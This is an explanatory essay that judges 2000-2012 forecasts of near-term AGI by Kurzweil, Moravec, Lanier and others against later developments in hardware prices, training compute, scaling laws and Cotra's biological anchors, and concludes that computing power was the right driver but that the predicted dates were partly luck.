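# Arguments about near-term general AI from 2000 to 2012, and how they have held up

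## What was being argued, and how to judge an old argument

Between about 2000 and 2012, computer scientists, inventors, neuroscientists and philosophers argued over whether a machine could match human general intelligence in the near term, meaning within about 10 to 30 years. Optimists thought it could, mainly because computers kept getting cheaper and brain science kept advancing. Sceptics answered that software lagged behind hardware, that nobody understood the brain, that AI programs failed outside the tasks they were designed for, or that a computer could never have a mind. They were arguing just before deep learning, a way of training neural networks, became the dominant approach in AI, so they lacked much of the evidence we have now.

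Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Narrow AI is AI built for one task or domain, such as playing chess. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so anyone judging an old claim needs to know the definition its author had in mind. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, defines AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but says the term is even less well defined than AI.

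The term "AGI" came into use in this period. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, recounts that by 2000 people were calling chess programs and spam filters "AI", and that a group of researchers planning a book in 2001 wanted a new name for the field's original ambition. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005 they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a little-noticed 1997 article on military technology.

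### AI from 2000 to 2012

For decades AI had mostly meant symbolic AI, in which programs are made of hand-written rules and explicit statements of fact. A symbolic program for medical diagnosis holds rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this disease", and chains them together to reach an answer. By 2000 this approach was in decline. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who revived neural networks, explained why in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Springtime for AI*. People have never set down most of what they know about the world as explicit steps, so no programmer can type it in. Attempts to solve this with elaborate databases of facts had little success.

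The field's reputation had fallen along with its hopes. In 1967, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would solve the problem of AI within a generation. Bengio recalls that by the mid-2000s the dream of human-level machines had almost disappeared among scientists, and even the word "AI" sounded unserious. Ben Goertzel, an advocate of AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s anyone who talked about real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase".

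Statistical methods did work. Engineers built usable spam filters, speech recognisers and translation programs by collecting examples of each task and fitting a model to them. Each program was a separate project with its own data, and improving a spam filter did not improve translation.

A neural network also learns from examples. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, set by training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Bengio's example is a photograph labelled "sunset". The network produces a guess, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to bring the guess closer to the label, and the process repeats over a huge number of pictures. The aim is a network that recognises sunsets it has never seen. Deep learning uses a network with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. According to *Deep learning* (2015), a survey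 in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the layers learn representations at several levels of abstraction. In a picture of an office, a late layer may respond to desks even though nobody labelled any desks.

In 2005 few people wanted to work on deep neural networks. Many researchers believed that training would get stuck in a "local minimum", a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that is still far from the best one. Networks of more than two or three layers had often failed in practice, which seemed to support this view. Hinton led a small Canadian programme that kept going, and Bengio, a member, remembers how hard it was to publish or even to persuade graduate students to join. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the quarrel, says that the symbolic movement had long mocked and ostracised neural-network researchers.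 It also maps the hundred authors cited most in 27,656 papers on artificial intelligence, who fall into two clusters.

The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gives a reason for the neglect beyond fashion. When computers are weak and data are scarce, a method that learns nearly everything from examples does worse than one with human knowledge built in. It therefore attracts little money, few people run the many failed experiments needed to get it working, and it goes on looking useless. That changed only when a single cheap graphics chip was enough to get impressive results. This explanation is one writer's reconstruction, made afterwards, but it fits Bengio's account. A sceptic in 2005 who judged neural networks by their results would have had good grounds for ignoring them.

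The public knew AI through two machines from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both were narrow systems, and the two sides of the debate drew opposite conclusions from them.

### The two camps, and one side's list of the other's arguments

The best-known optimist was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level machines by 2029 and, around 2045, a "singularity", a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The small community around Goertzel and Legg was also optimistic, and wanted to build AGI as well as predict it.

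The sceptics never formed a single group. They included the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, the biologist Thomas Ray and, towards the end of the period, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Some thought AGI impossible, while others thought it was only a long way off. The two camps did argue face to face. Lanier and Kurzweil spoke in succession at a technology event, and Lanier wrote a postscript about it. Kurzweil's reply, *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT* (2001), began by accepting that the two men agreed on many things. At the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, Kurzweil devoted a whole talk to answering critics. The New Atlantis reported at the time that the talk included a list of things computers could by then do that critics had once said they could not.

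Chapter 9 of Kurzweil's 2005 book is the most convenient list of sceptical arguments from the period. Alan reprints much of it in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, a title openly hostile to the sceptics. Kurzweil summarises thirteen criticisms and then adds another, plain incredulity.

| Criticism | What the critics held | Kurzweil's reply |
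|---|---|---|
| Incredulity | Changes this profound will not happen | Cautious scientists underrate what generations of later technology can do |
| Malthus | Exponential trends run out of resources | Limits exist, but they lie far beyond the computing power of brains |
| Software | Hardware races ahead while software stands still | Software improves too, if more slowly, and brain research will supply the design |
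| Analog processing | Digital bits are too rigid to match the brain's gradations | Digital machines can simulate analog ones as precisely as anyone likes |
| Complexity of neural processing | Real neurons are far more intricate than the units in a neural network | Detailed models of several dozen brain regions exist, and the genome holds a manageable amount of design information |
| Microtubules and quantum computing | Consciousness needs quantum computing inside neurons | No evidence supports this, and machines could use quantum effects as well |
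| Church–Turing thesis | There are problems no computer can solve | People cannot solve them in general either |
| Failure rates | Complex computer systems fail at alarming rates | Critical systems rarely fail, and people make mistakes too |
| Lock-in | Huge investments in old systems block change | Information technology has changed fast in spite of them |
| Ontology | A machine that follows rules understands nothing | Understanding belongs to the whole system, as it does in a brain |
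| Rich–poor divide | Only the rich will benefit | Prices fall until the technology is almost free |
| Government regulation | Governments will slow the technology down | Regulation has had little measurable effect so far |
| Theism | Matter alone cannot account for mind | Machines as complex as brains will be no more "hollow" than people |
| Holism | Only living things have the wholeness of organisms | Machines can use the same design principles |

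Kurzweil opposes the criticisms he lists, and this shows in how he presents them. He states each one in a line or two and answers it immediately. The criticisms are also aimed at the book's whole vision, of which AGI is only one part. His leading example of incredulity is the chemist Richard Smalley calling the idea of tiny robots in the bloodstream "silly". Two objections that are prominent elsewhere in the period get no heading of their own. One is brittleness, which means that a system tends to fail outright when conditions depart slightly from those it was built for. The other is Dreyfus's complaint that researchers kept mistaking an early success for the first step on a continuous path to intelligence. Kurzweil mentions the poor record of earlier forecasters only in passing, under incredulity.

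The fourteen criticisms on the list are also of different kinds. Six of them (Malthus, software, neural complexity, failure rates, lock-in and regulation) are mainly about pace, and a person could accept all six and still expect AGI in 2150. Five others (analog processing, microtubules, the Church–Turing thesis, theism and holism) would rule out human-level digital computers at any date. The criticism from ontology concerns what a machine understands, which may make no difference to the work it can do, and the rich–poor divide is a worry about what happens if the optimists are right. The sceptics were therefore making several different claims, and it would be odd if these had all turned out right or all turned out wrong.

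### What happened from 2012 to December 2026

The usual starting date for the deep learning boom is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Accounts differ on how sudden this was. The 2015 *Nature* survey describes networks of this type as largely forsaken in computer vision until then. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects that such a network had already beaten people at reading traffic signs in a 2011 contest, with half the human error rate. The ideas were mostly old. The new ingredients were graphics chips made for video games, which gave what Bengio calls an immediate tenfold increase in computing speed, and large collections of labelled images. In 2016 a neural network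 defeated Lee Se-dol, a top player of the board game Go.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which every part of a text can draw directly on every other part, and which runs efficiently on many chips at once. It made large language models practical. Such a model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous and varied body of text. This stage is called pretraining because it comes before anyone adapts the model to particular uses. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could translate, summarise and answer questions from a few examples in its input, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made a model of this kind available to the general public. In March 2025 researchers at UC San Diego ran a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and guess who is human. The judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, as Johnson reports for the university.

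Reasoning models followed in 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Agents are models that use tools. They run programs, browse the web, look at the results and continue through many steps. One measure of an agent is its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Huxiu reports a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%.

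Many tasks that people once called out of reach are now done. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. A computer has checked the proof, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of formal code to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several results from ten days of that month, and adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

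People who know the systems well disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When Astra came out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. It then sets out Astra's results, which are uneven. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the model scored 97.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, where it must work out the aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work, it scored 41.4%.

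Academics were already split before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that it does, because no person is perfect or masters every field and it is unfair to demand either of a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Goertzel finds that even Astra lacks a creative spark, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models. If general AI must do "nearly all the intellectual work people can do", the office-work score looks like the best reason to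 hold back from saying it has arrived. Still, the disagreement is now about where to draw the line, and no system in 2005 was close to it.

### Four parts of an argument

An argument about the future of AI can be right in one place and wrong in another. It helps to take each one apart:

1. Its description of the AI of its day. Was that accurate?
2. The obstacle or driver it named, which is whatever its author thought would hold AI back or push it forward. Was it real, and what became of it?
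3. The inference from these to a forecast. Does the forecast follow, or is a premise missing?
4. The forecast itself. What was supposed to happen, by when, and how sure was the author?

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* similarly rewrites Kurzweil's case as numbered steps, which makes its gaps immediately visible. One step is that machines will be better than brains because they have certain advantages, such as accuracy. This doesn't follow, because a pocket calculator also has such advantages and isn't better than a brain overall.

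An invented example shows why the parts of an argument need separate marks. Suppose a critic wrote in 2003 that computing would stop getting cheaper in 2006, so no machine would hold a fluent conversation by 2015. No machine did, but computing kept getting cheaper. The critic was right about the date but wrong about the reason, and anyone who used the same reasoning to make a forecast about 2025 would have been badly wrong.

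Take a critic who wrote in 2004: "Nobody understands how the brain recognises a face, so no machine will do it for fifty years." The premise was true, but the conclusion also needs a second premise, that a machine has to recognise faces the way the brain does. In 2016 Bengio wrote in Scientific American that computers recognised faces almost as well as people under certain conditions, and they did so with networks that only loosely resemble real neurons. Optimists can make the same mistake: "Computers will be far cheaper by 2020, so by 2020 every home will have a robot that cooks dinner." Computers did get far cheaper, but the argument also needs the premise that cheaper computers are enough to put such a robot in every home.

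The deadline in a forecast matters too. "Not by 2020" and "not this century" are very different forecasts. The 2020 claim came true, but it earns little credit because most optimists would have agreed with it. Suppose that in 2005 a sceptic gave AGI by 2020 a 1% chance and an optimist gave it 10%. The sceptic therefore assigned 99% to what happened and the optimist 90%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. That would move an undecided onlooker from 50% confidence in the sceptic to about 52%. Had AGI arrived, the ratio would have been 10 to 1 in the optimist's favour.

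"Not this century" is a much bolder claim. Nobody can confirm it before 2100, but a single success could refute it at any time, and until then evidence can make it more or less plausible. By Chen and colleagues' standard, it has already failed. By Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, it had not failed as of GPT-5, but its defenders would not have expected a rise from 27% to 57% in two years.

Some forecasts are too vague to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, written by someone who broadly shares Kurzweil's outlook, criticizes the book for presenting detailed stories as predictions instead of predicting a general kind of change and using the stories to illustrate it. A story with ten details will usually get some of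 them wrong even when its main idea is sound, so a fair judge has to decide which details the argument needed.

Hindsight also makes old arguments hard to judge, because an argument can be wrong and still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. gwern, who dismissed neural networks along with nearly everyone else, asks whether the doubters were wrong or just unlucky, and cannot remember seeing a graph in the 1990s that should have changed their minds.

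## Evidence from hardware trends

The optimists' central argument was based on the falling price of computing. They estimated how many calculations a human brain does in a second, extended the long fall in prices to find the year when an affordable machine could do as many, and added some time for people to work out the software. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this calculation most carefully, Kurzweil made it famous, and Legg's forecast for AGI drew on the same price trend.

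### How much computing a brain does

Nobody can count a brain's calculations directly, so Moravec started with a piece of nervous tissue that engineers could already imitate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took the retina, the thin sheet at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it. Each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

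1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, whose special chess chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because the only basis for Kasparov's figure is that it makes the two estimates agree.

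Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is also shaky. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be bigger than retinal ones, and his estimate rose tenfold. *Brain limits*, an essay on Ralph Merkle's website, also scales by the number of neurons and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁴, because published counts of the brain's neurons differed by a factor of 100.

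Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons. In Edge's *The Singularity* he describes a hundred trillion of them working at once and puts the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, which comes to 200 per connection. His 2005 book took a different route, through computer models of small brain regions. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, that makes 10¹⁵. A model of part of the hearing system pointed to about 10¹⁴. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), also gives a figure for imitating every neuron in detail:

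10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹.

So the two men's estimates from this period run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, depending on how much of the brain's detail matters.

### From a price to a date

Moravec wanted to know when the hardware would cost $1,000, since he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they were cheaper than people. By his figures, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990. Reaching his brain estimate of 10¹⁴ takes a hundred-million-fold improvement, or between 26 and 27 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, as it did in the 1980s, the hardware reaches that price in 2030, and Moravec's own answer was "before 2030". The date is 2043 if each doubling takes two years, as in the decades after the war, and 2017 at the 12-month pace that Moravec thought he saw in the late 1990s. At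 18 months per doubling, each hundredfold increase in the brain estimate adds ten years.

Kurzweil expected the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. He wrote in Scientific American that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was by then doubling every year. His explanation was feedback. Better computers help people design better computers, and a growing industry puts more money into the job. The appendix fits a curve to the twentieth-century data, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

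log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00

The right-hand side rises exponentially, so the growth rate itself increases over time. With ordinary exponential growth, it would rise in a straight line. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023. The book's main text gives a date of about 2020, which allows for shortcuts such as special-purpose chips.

The allowance for software is the weakest part of the argument. In *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil expected brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 by 2020, the software around 2030, and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. (He soon bet money on 2029 in a wager with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.) He granted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and relied on brain research to supply the rest. But AI Impacts points out that he never compared the speed of software and hardware progress,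 so his argument gives no reason to expect the software ten years after the hardware rather than fifty.

Kurzweil's later date of 2045 is less well supported. He estimated that the computers built each year would match the combined computing power of all living human brains in the early 2030s and exceed it a billionfold by the mid-2040s, which is when he predicted the singularity. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why a billionfold excess should be the threshold.

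### What $1,000 actually bought

The best record of prices covers graphics chips, or GPUs, which run many calculations at once and do most of the computation in training AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses data from the research institute Epoch AI. It divides a chip's theoretical top speed on 32-bit numbers by its purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling costs. Ponce's chart of the data shows that the best GPU of 2008 gave about 500 million calculations per second per dollar, and the best of 2022 gave over 50 billion.

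AI chips now mostly work with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI therefore measures chip speed in "bit-operations" per second, which is operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 or 8 gives the operations per second on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Bit-operations per second per dollar had grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and the last row of this table assumes one more year at that rate.

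| Year | Kurzweil's curve, calculations per second for $1,000 | What $1,000 bought | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | none |
| 2020 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹³ (interpolated) | about 40-fold |
| 2022 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 100-fold |
| 2026 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ (8-bit) | 400- to 800-fold |

Inflation since the forecasts changes these numbers by less than a factor of two.

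Three years after the book came out, Kurzweil's curve was only slightly too low, but the acceleration it predicted did not happen. Between 2008 and 2022, performance per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years, whereas the curve predicted a doubling time of one year, then less. An Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, which the computing vendor Hyperbolic summarises, found similar doubling times of 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research and 2.46 years for all GPUs in the study.

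Moravec did better with his forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. AI chips passed that level per $1,000 between 2024 and 2026, depending on the precision. This verdict is somewhat generous, because an 8-bit multiplication is simpler than the instructions he was counting, and nobody can buy $1,000 worth of an Nvidia H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025. Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ for $1,000 has still not been met. If performance per dollar keeps growing at 49% a year, it should be met between 2036 and 2038, more than fifteen years late.

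### Running a model and training one

By Moravec's measure, brain-equivalent hardware existed long before it was cheap. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer due for completion around 2005, was designed for 3.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. It did not produce general AI, and people at the time could reasonably take this as evidence that hardware was never the obstacle.

Much of the explanation is that a brain estimate covers only the computation needed to *run* an intelligence. A neural network has to be trained first, and training takes vastly more computation than answering a question. GPT-3, which was well short of human level, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Blue Gene/L would have needed nine years at full speed to do that.

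The amount of computation used in training has grown since. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays New York Times figures of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Blue Gene/L would have needed more than 80,000 years to train Astra. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some strong models need less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports Anthropic's statement that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶, though a reply there notes that its largest models could still have used more.

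Moravec did see that training a robot could require more computing power than running it. He imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. But he never estimated how much computing the training would take, and he didn't account for it when he predicted a date.

Moravec also misjudged who would pay for AI research, which he expected to wait for cheap machines. In 1998, a supercomputer with close to the brain's computing power cost tens of millions of dollars, and he asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human". Companies now pay for expensive computing because, as his own remark about copying implies, they can train a model once and then sell its work to millions of people. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*,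 Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Spending of this kind raised training compute more than cheaper chips did. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chips give 1.5 times as much per dollar each year, buyers must be making up the remaining factor of about 3.4 with more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs alone supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. On a multiplicative scale, falling chip prices, on which the optimists had based their whole forecast, account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. This share is rough because the two rates cover slightly different years.

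### Scaling laws

Even with the right numbers for hardware, the early argument lacked a central step, a reason why more computing should make a machine more intelligent.

Moravec had some evidence that faster hardware would improve AI. He observed that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because research groups bought smaller and cheaper machines. He blamed AI's poor record on this. When researchers got faster computers in the 1990s, programs began to read print and recognise speech. His best example was chess, where researchers never lost access to big machines. Over forty years, chess programs went from terrible to champion level, with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine.

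This was decent evidence about chess, but it gave no basis for predicting what a thousand times more computing would do for a machine's abilities in general, since each of these tasks had its own program.

Scaling laws supplied something closer to that. Around 2020, researchers training language models of many sizes found that the models' error at predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. The curve is a power law:

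L = E + k / C^α

L is the average error, C is the amount of training computation, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate k and α from small training runs, then use the formula to forecast a big one. If α is 0.05, using ten times the computation removes about 11% of the avoidable error, and halving the avoidable error takes about a million times the computation. These returns are terrible by most standards, but computation that grows fivefold a year increases a millionfold in less than nine years.

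This helped the hardware argument in two ways. Predicting text well draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic, programming and many other skills, so a drop in one measure, prediction error, reflected progress on many tasks at once. A company could also estimate what a large training run would achieve before paying for it, which made very large runs easier to justify.

The scaling law forecasts prediction error, but nobody has a formula for telling from that error whether a model can do an accountant's job. It also didn't predict the jump around 2024, when developers found that models could take on much longer tasks if they did more computation while answering. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held.

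### "Trends end"

Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) used dinosaurs to argue against assuming that a growth trend will continue. Dinosaurs grew ever larger in an arms race, and a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit the curve. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) raised the same objection about computer chips. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, held partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Chip makers had never denied that it would run into physical limits, and many feared it would do so soon.

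The optimists had good historical grounds for expecting progress to continue. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers published many articles explaining why chips could hardly shrink further, and that progress then sped up. Similar articles appeared in 1996. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then a plateau, and that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Transistors had replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

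The sceptics were right that computing would fall behind the optimists' forecasts. From 2008 to 2022, the computing power that $1,000 could buy grew 100-fold, while Kurzweil's curve implied a factor of about 16,000. Still, few people would call a 100-fold gain in 14 years the end of a trend. The optimists had also expected more exotic technology. Moravec, for example, thought that components exploiting quantum interference would start to appear in ordinary circuits within about a decade. Instead, much of the gain came from GPUs that do more calculations in parallel, and later from less precise arithmetic.

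Lanier's warning about dinosaurs probably applies better to spending than to chips. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, from an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If that growth continued for three more years, Anthropic alone would be spending more than $2.5 trillion a year.

### "Speed is not intelligence"

Lanier saw computers getting faster, but wrote that "it doesn't directly follow that computer science is also improving exponentially". Some founders of AI held a stronger view. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research, maintained in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough, and joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins.

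The objection is correct if taken literally. Deep Blue's program would play stronger chess on a 2026 machine, but it still couldn't write a letter. Recent prices show how much progress has come from sources other than hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year, while Epoch AI's figures show chips improving only about 1.5-fold a year. Better algorithms and economic forces such as competition must account for the rest.

 

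The objection that AI first needed an Einstein-level insight turned out to be a poor reason to expect little from faster machines. Neural networks were decades old when cheap GPUs made them work. The faster hardware let researchers find out which of their existing ideas were good.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, revised the hardware argument to focus on training. Cotra considered "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, Cotra started with the brain's computation, but then estimated how much computation it would take to train a network of that size.

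Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, called "anchors". One anchor was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Others assumed that the network had to learn tasks of different lengths, from seconds to years. Cotra then projected how soon changes in spending, chip prices and algorithms would make the training affordable. The central forecast was the 2050s.

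In a 2026 review, Alexander found most of Cotra's model sound but one number badly off. The analyst John Crox used Epoch AI's data to compare the model's assumptions with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Combined, these factors made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If those rates stayed constant, a trillionfold gap would close in 12 years instead of 22.

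Cotra's mistake came from relying mainly on one study of image recognition, then assuming slower progress for transformative AI than the study found. The study found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

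A commenter on the review offered a less innocent explanation, that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that a different figure for algorithms would have led to adjustments elsewhere. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had used the only suitable study. The commenter answered that Cotra's later update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the earlier forecast could have been adjusted too, but neither side can prove its case.

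These reassessments also have a weakness, because they judge Cotra's forecast mainly against newer forecasts. When Crox put the updated numbers into a 2023 extension of the model, it gave 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". This shows only that the predictions agree, since 2030 has not come yet.

### The right driver and a lucky date

Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computing power would be central to progress in AI. Anyone who ignored it after 2005 would have been badly surprised.

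The forecasters' dates deserve less credit. Kurzweil expected chips to become far cheaper than they did and left out the cost of training, and both errors should have made his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 much too early. But he also failed to foresee that companies would spend billions of dollars on computing for AI and that algorithms would triple in efficiency every year, both of which made an earlier date more likely. If his forecast proves right, it will be partly because these large errors offset each other.

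The method could also give widely different dates. Estimates for the brain ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, and hardware would take 17 years to cross that range at one doubling a year, or nearly 30 at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Moravec's own forecasts changed over time. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was twenty years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. He didn't arrive at 2020 or 2030 until the 1980s.

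Cotra's model included training, spending and algorithms, and its central date was about twenty years later than Kurzweil's. On present evidence, Kurzweil's cruder calculation came closer, which is a reason to be wary of judging either method by the date it predicted.

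## Evidence from experience with software

Kurzweil allowed about ten years for software to catch up with brain-equivalent hardware. Jaron Lanier thought the whole forecast failed on this point. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information. But he asked readers to judge his argument about software separately, and it doesn't depend on the rest. He thought people who expected machines to overtake humanity around 2020 had confused the ideal computers of theory with real computers, which sometimes break for reasons nobody can work out.

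### The laptop that took all night

Lanier accepted the hardware trend. He guessed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap product in about thirty years, and he thought it reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do what a brain does. But he called software the "Great Shame of computer science", because it hardly improved as machines got faster. The industry's great hope in 2000 was Linux, an operating system modelled on Unix, which Lanier had already hated in the 1970s.

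His example for non-technical readers was file indexing. Around 1990 he had a program that indexed all his files so that he could search them by content, which took about an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was far faster and had far more capacity, and the indexing ran overnight.

Part of the explanation is that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file with every other file needs about n²/2 comparisons for n files. If the disk fills up with 100 times as many files, the program has to make 10,000 times as many comparisons, which takes 100 times as long even on a processor 100 times as fast.

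Components also improve at different speeds. Disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data off them. With a disk 100 times as big and a connection ten times as fast, reading everything takes ten times as long, which is about the difference between an hour and a night. (These round numbers are only an illustration, since Lanier gave none.)

Lanier also argued that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, so it requires "perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". One wrong character can stop a program. Brittleness leads to legacy code, old code that nobody dares to replace because other programs depend on it. The bigger a program gets, the more legacy code it contains, and the more time programmers spend on small incompatibilities between parts that other people wrote for other purposes. Planning ahead would help, but it is slow and expensive, and faster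 chips push companies to release new versions quickly.

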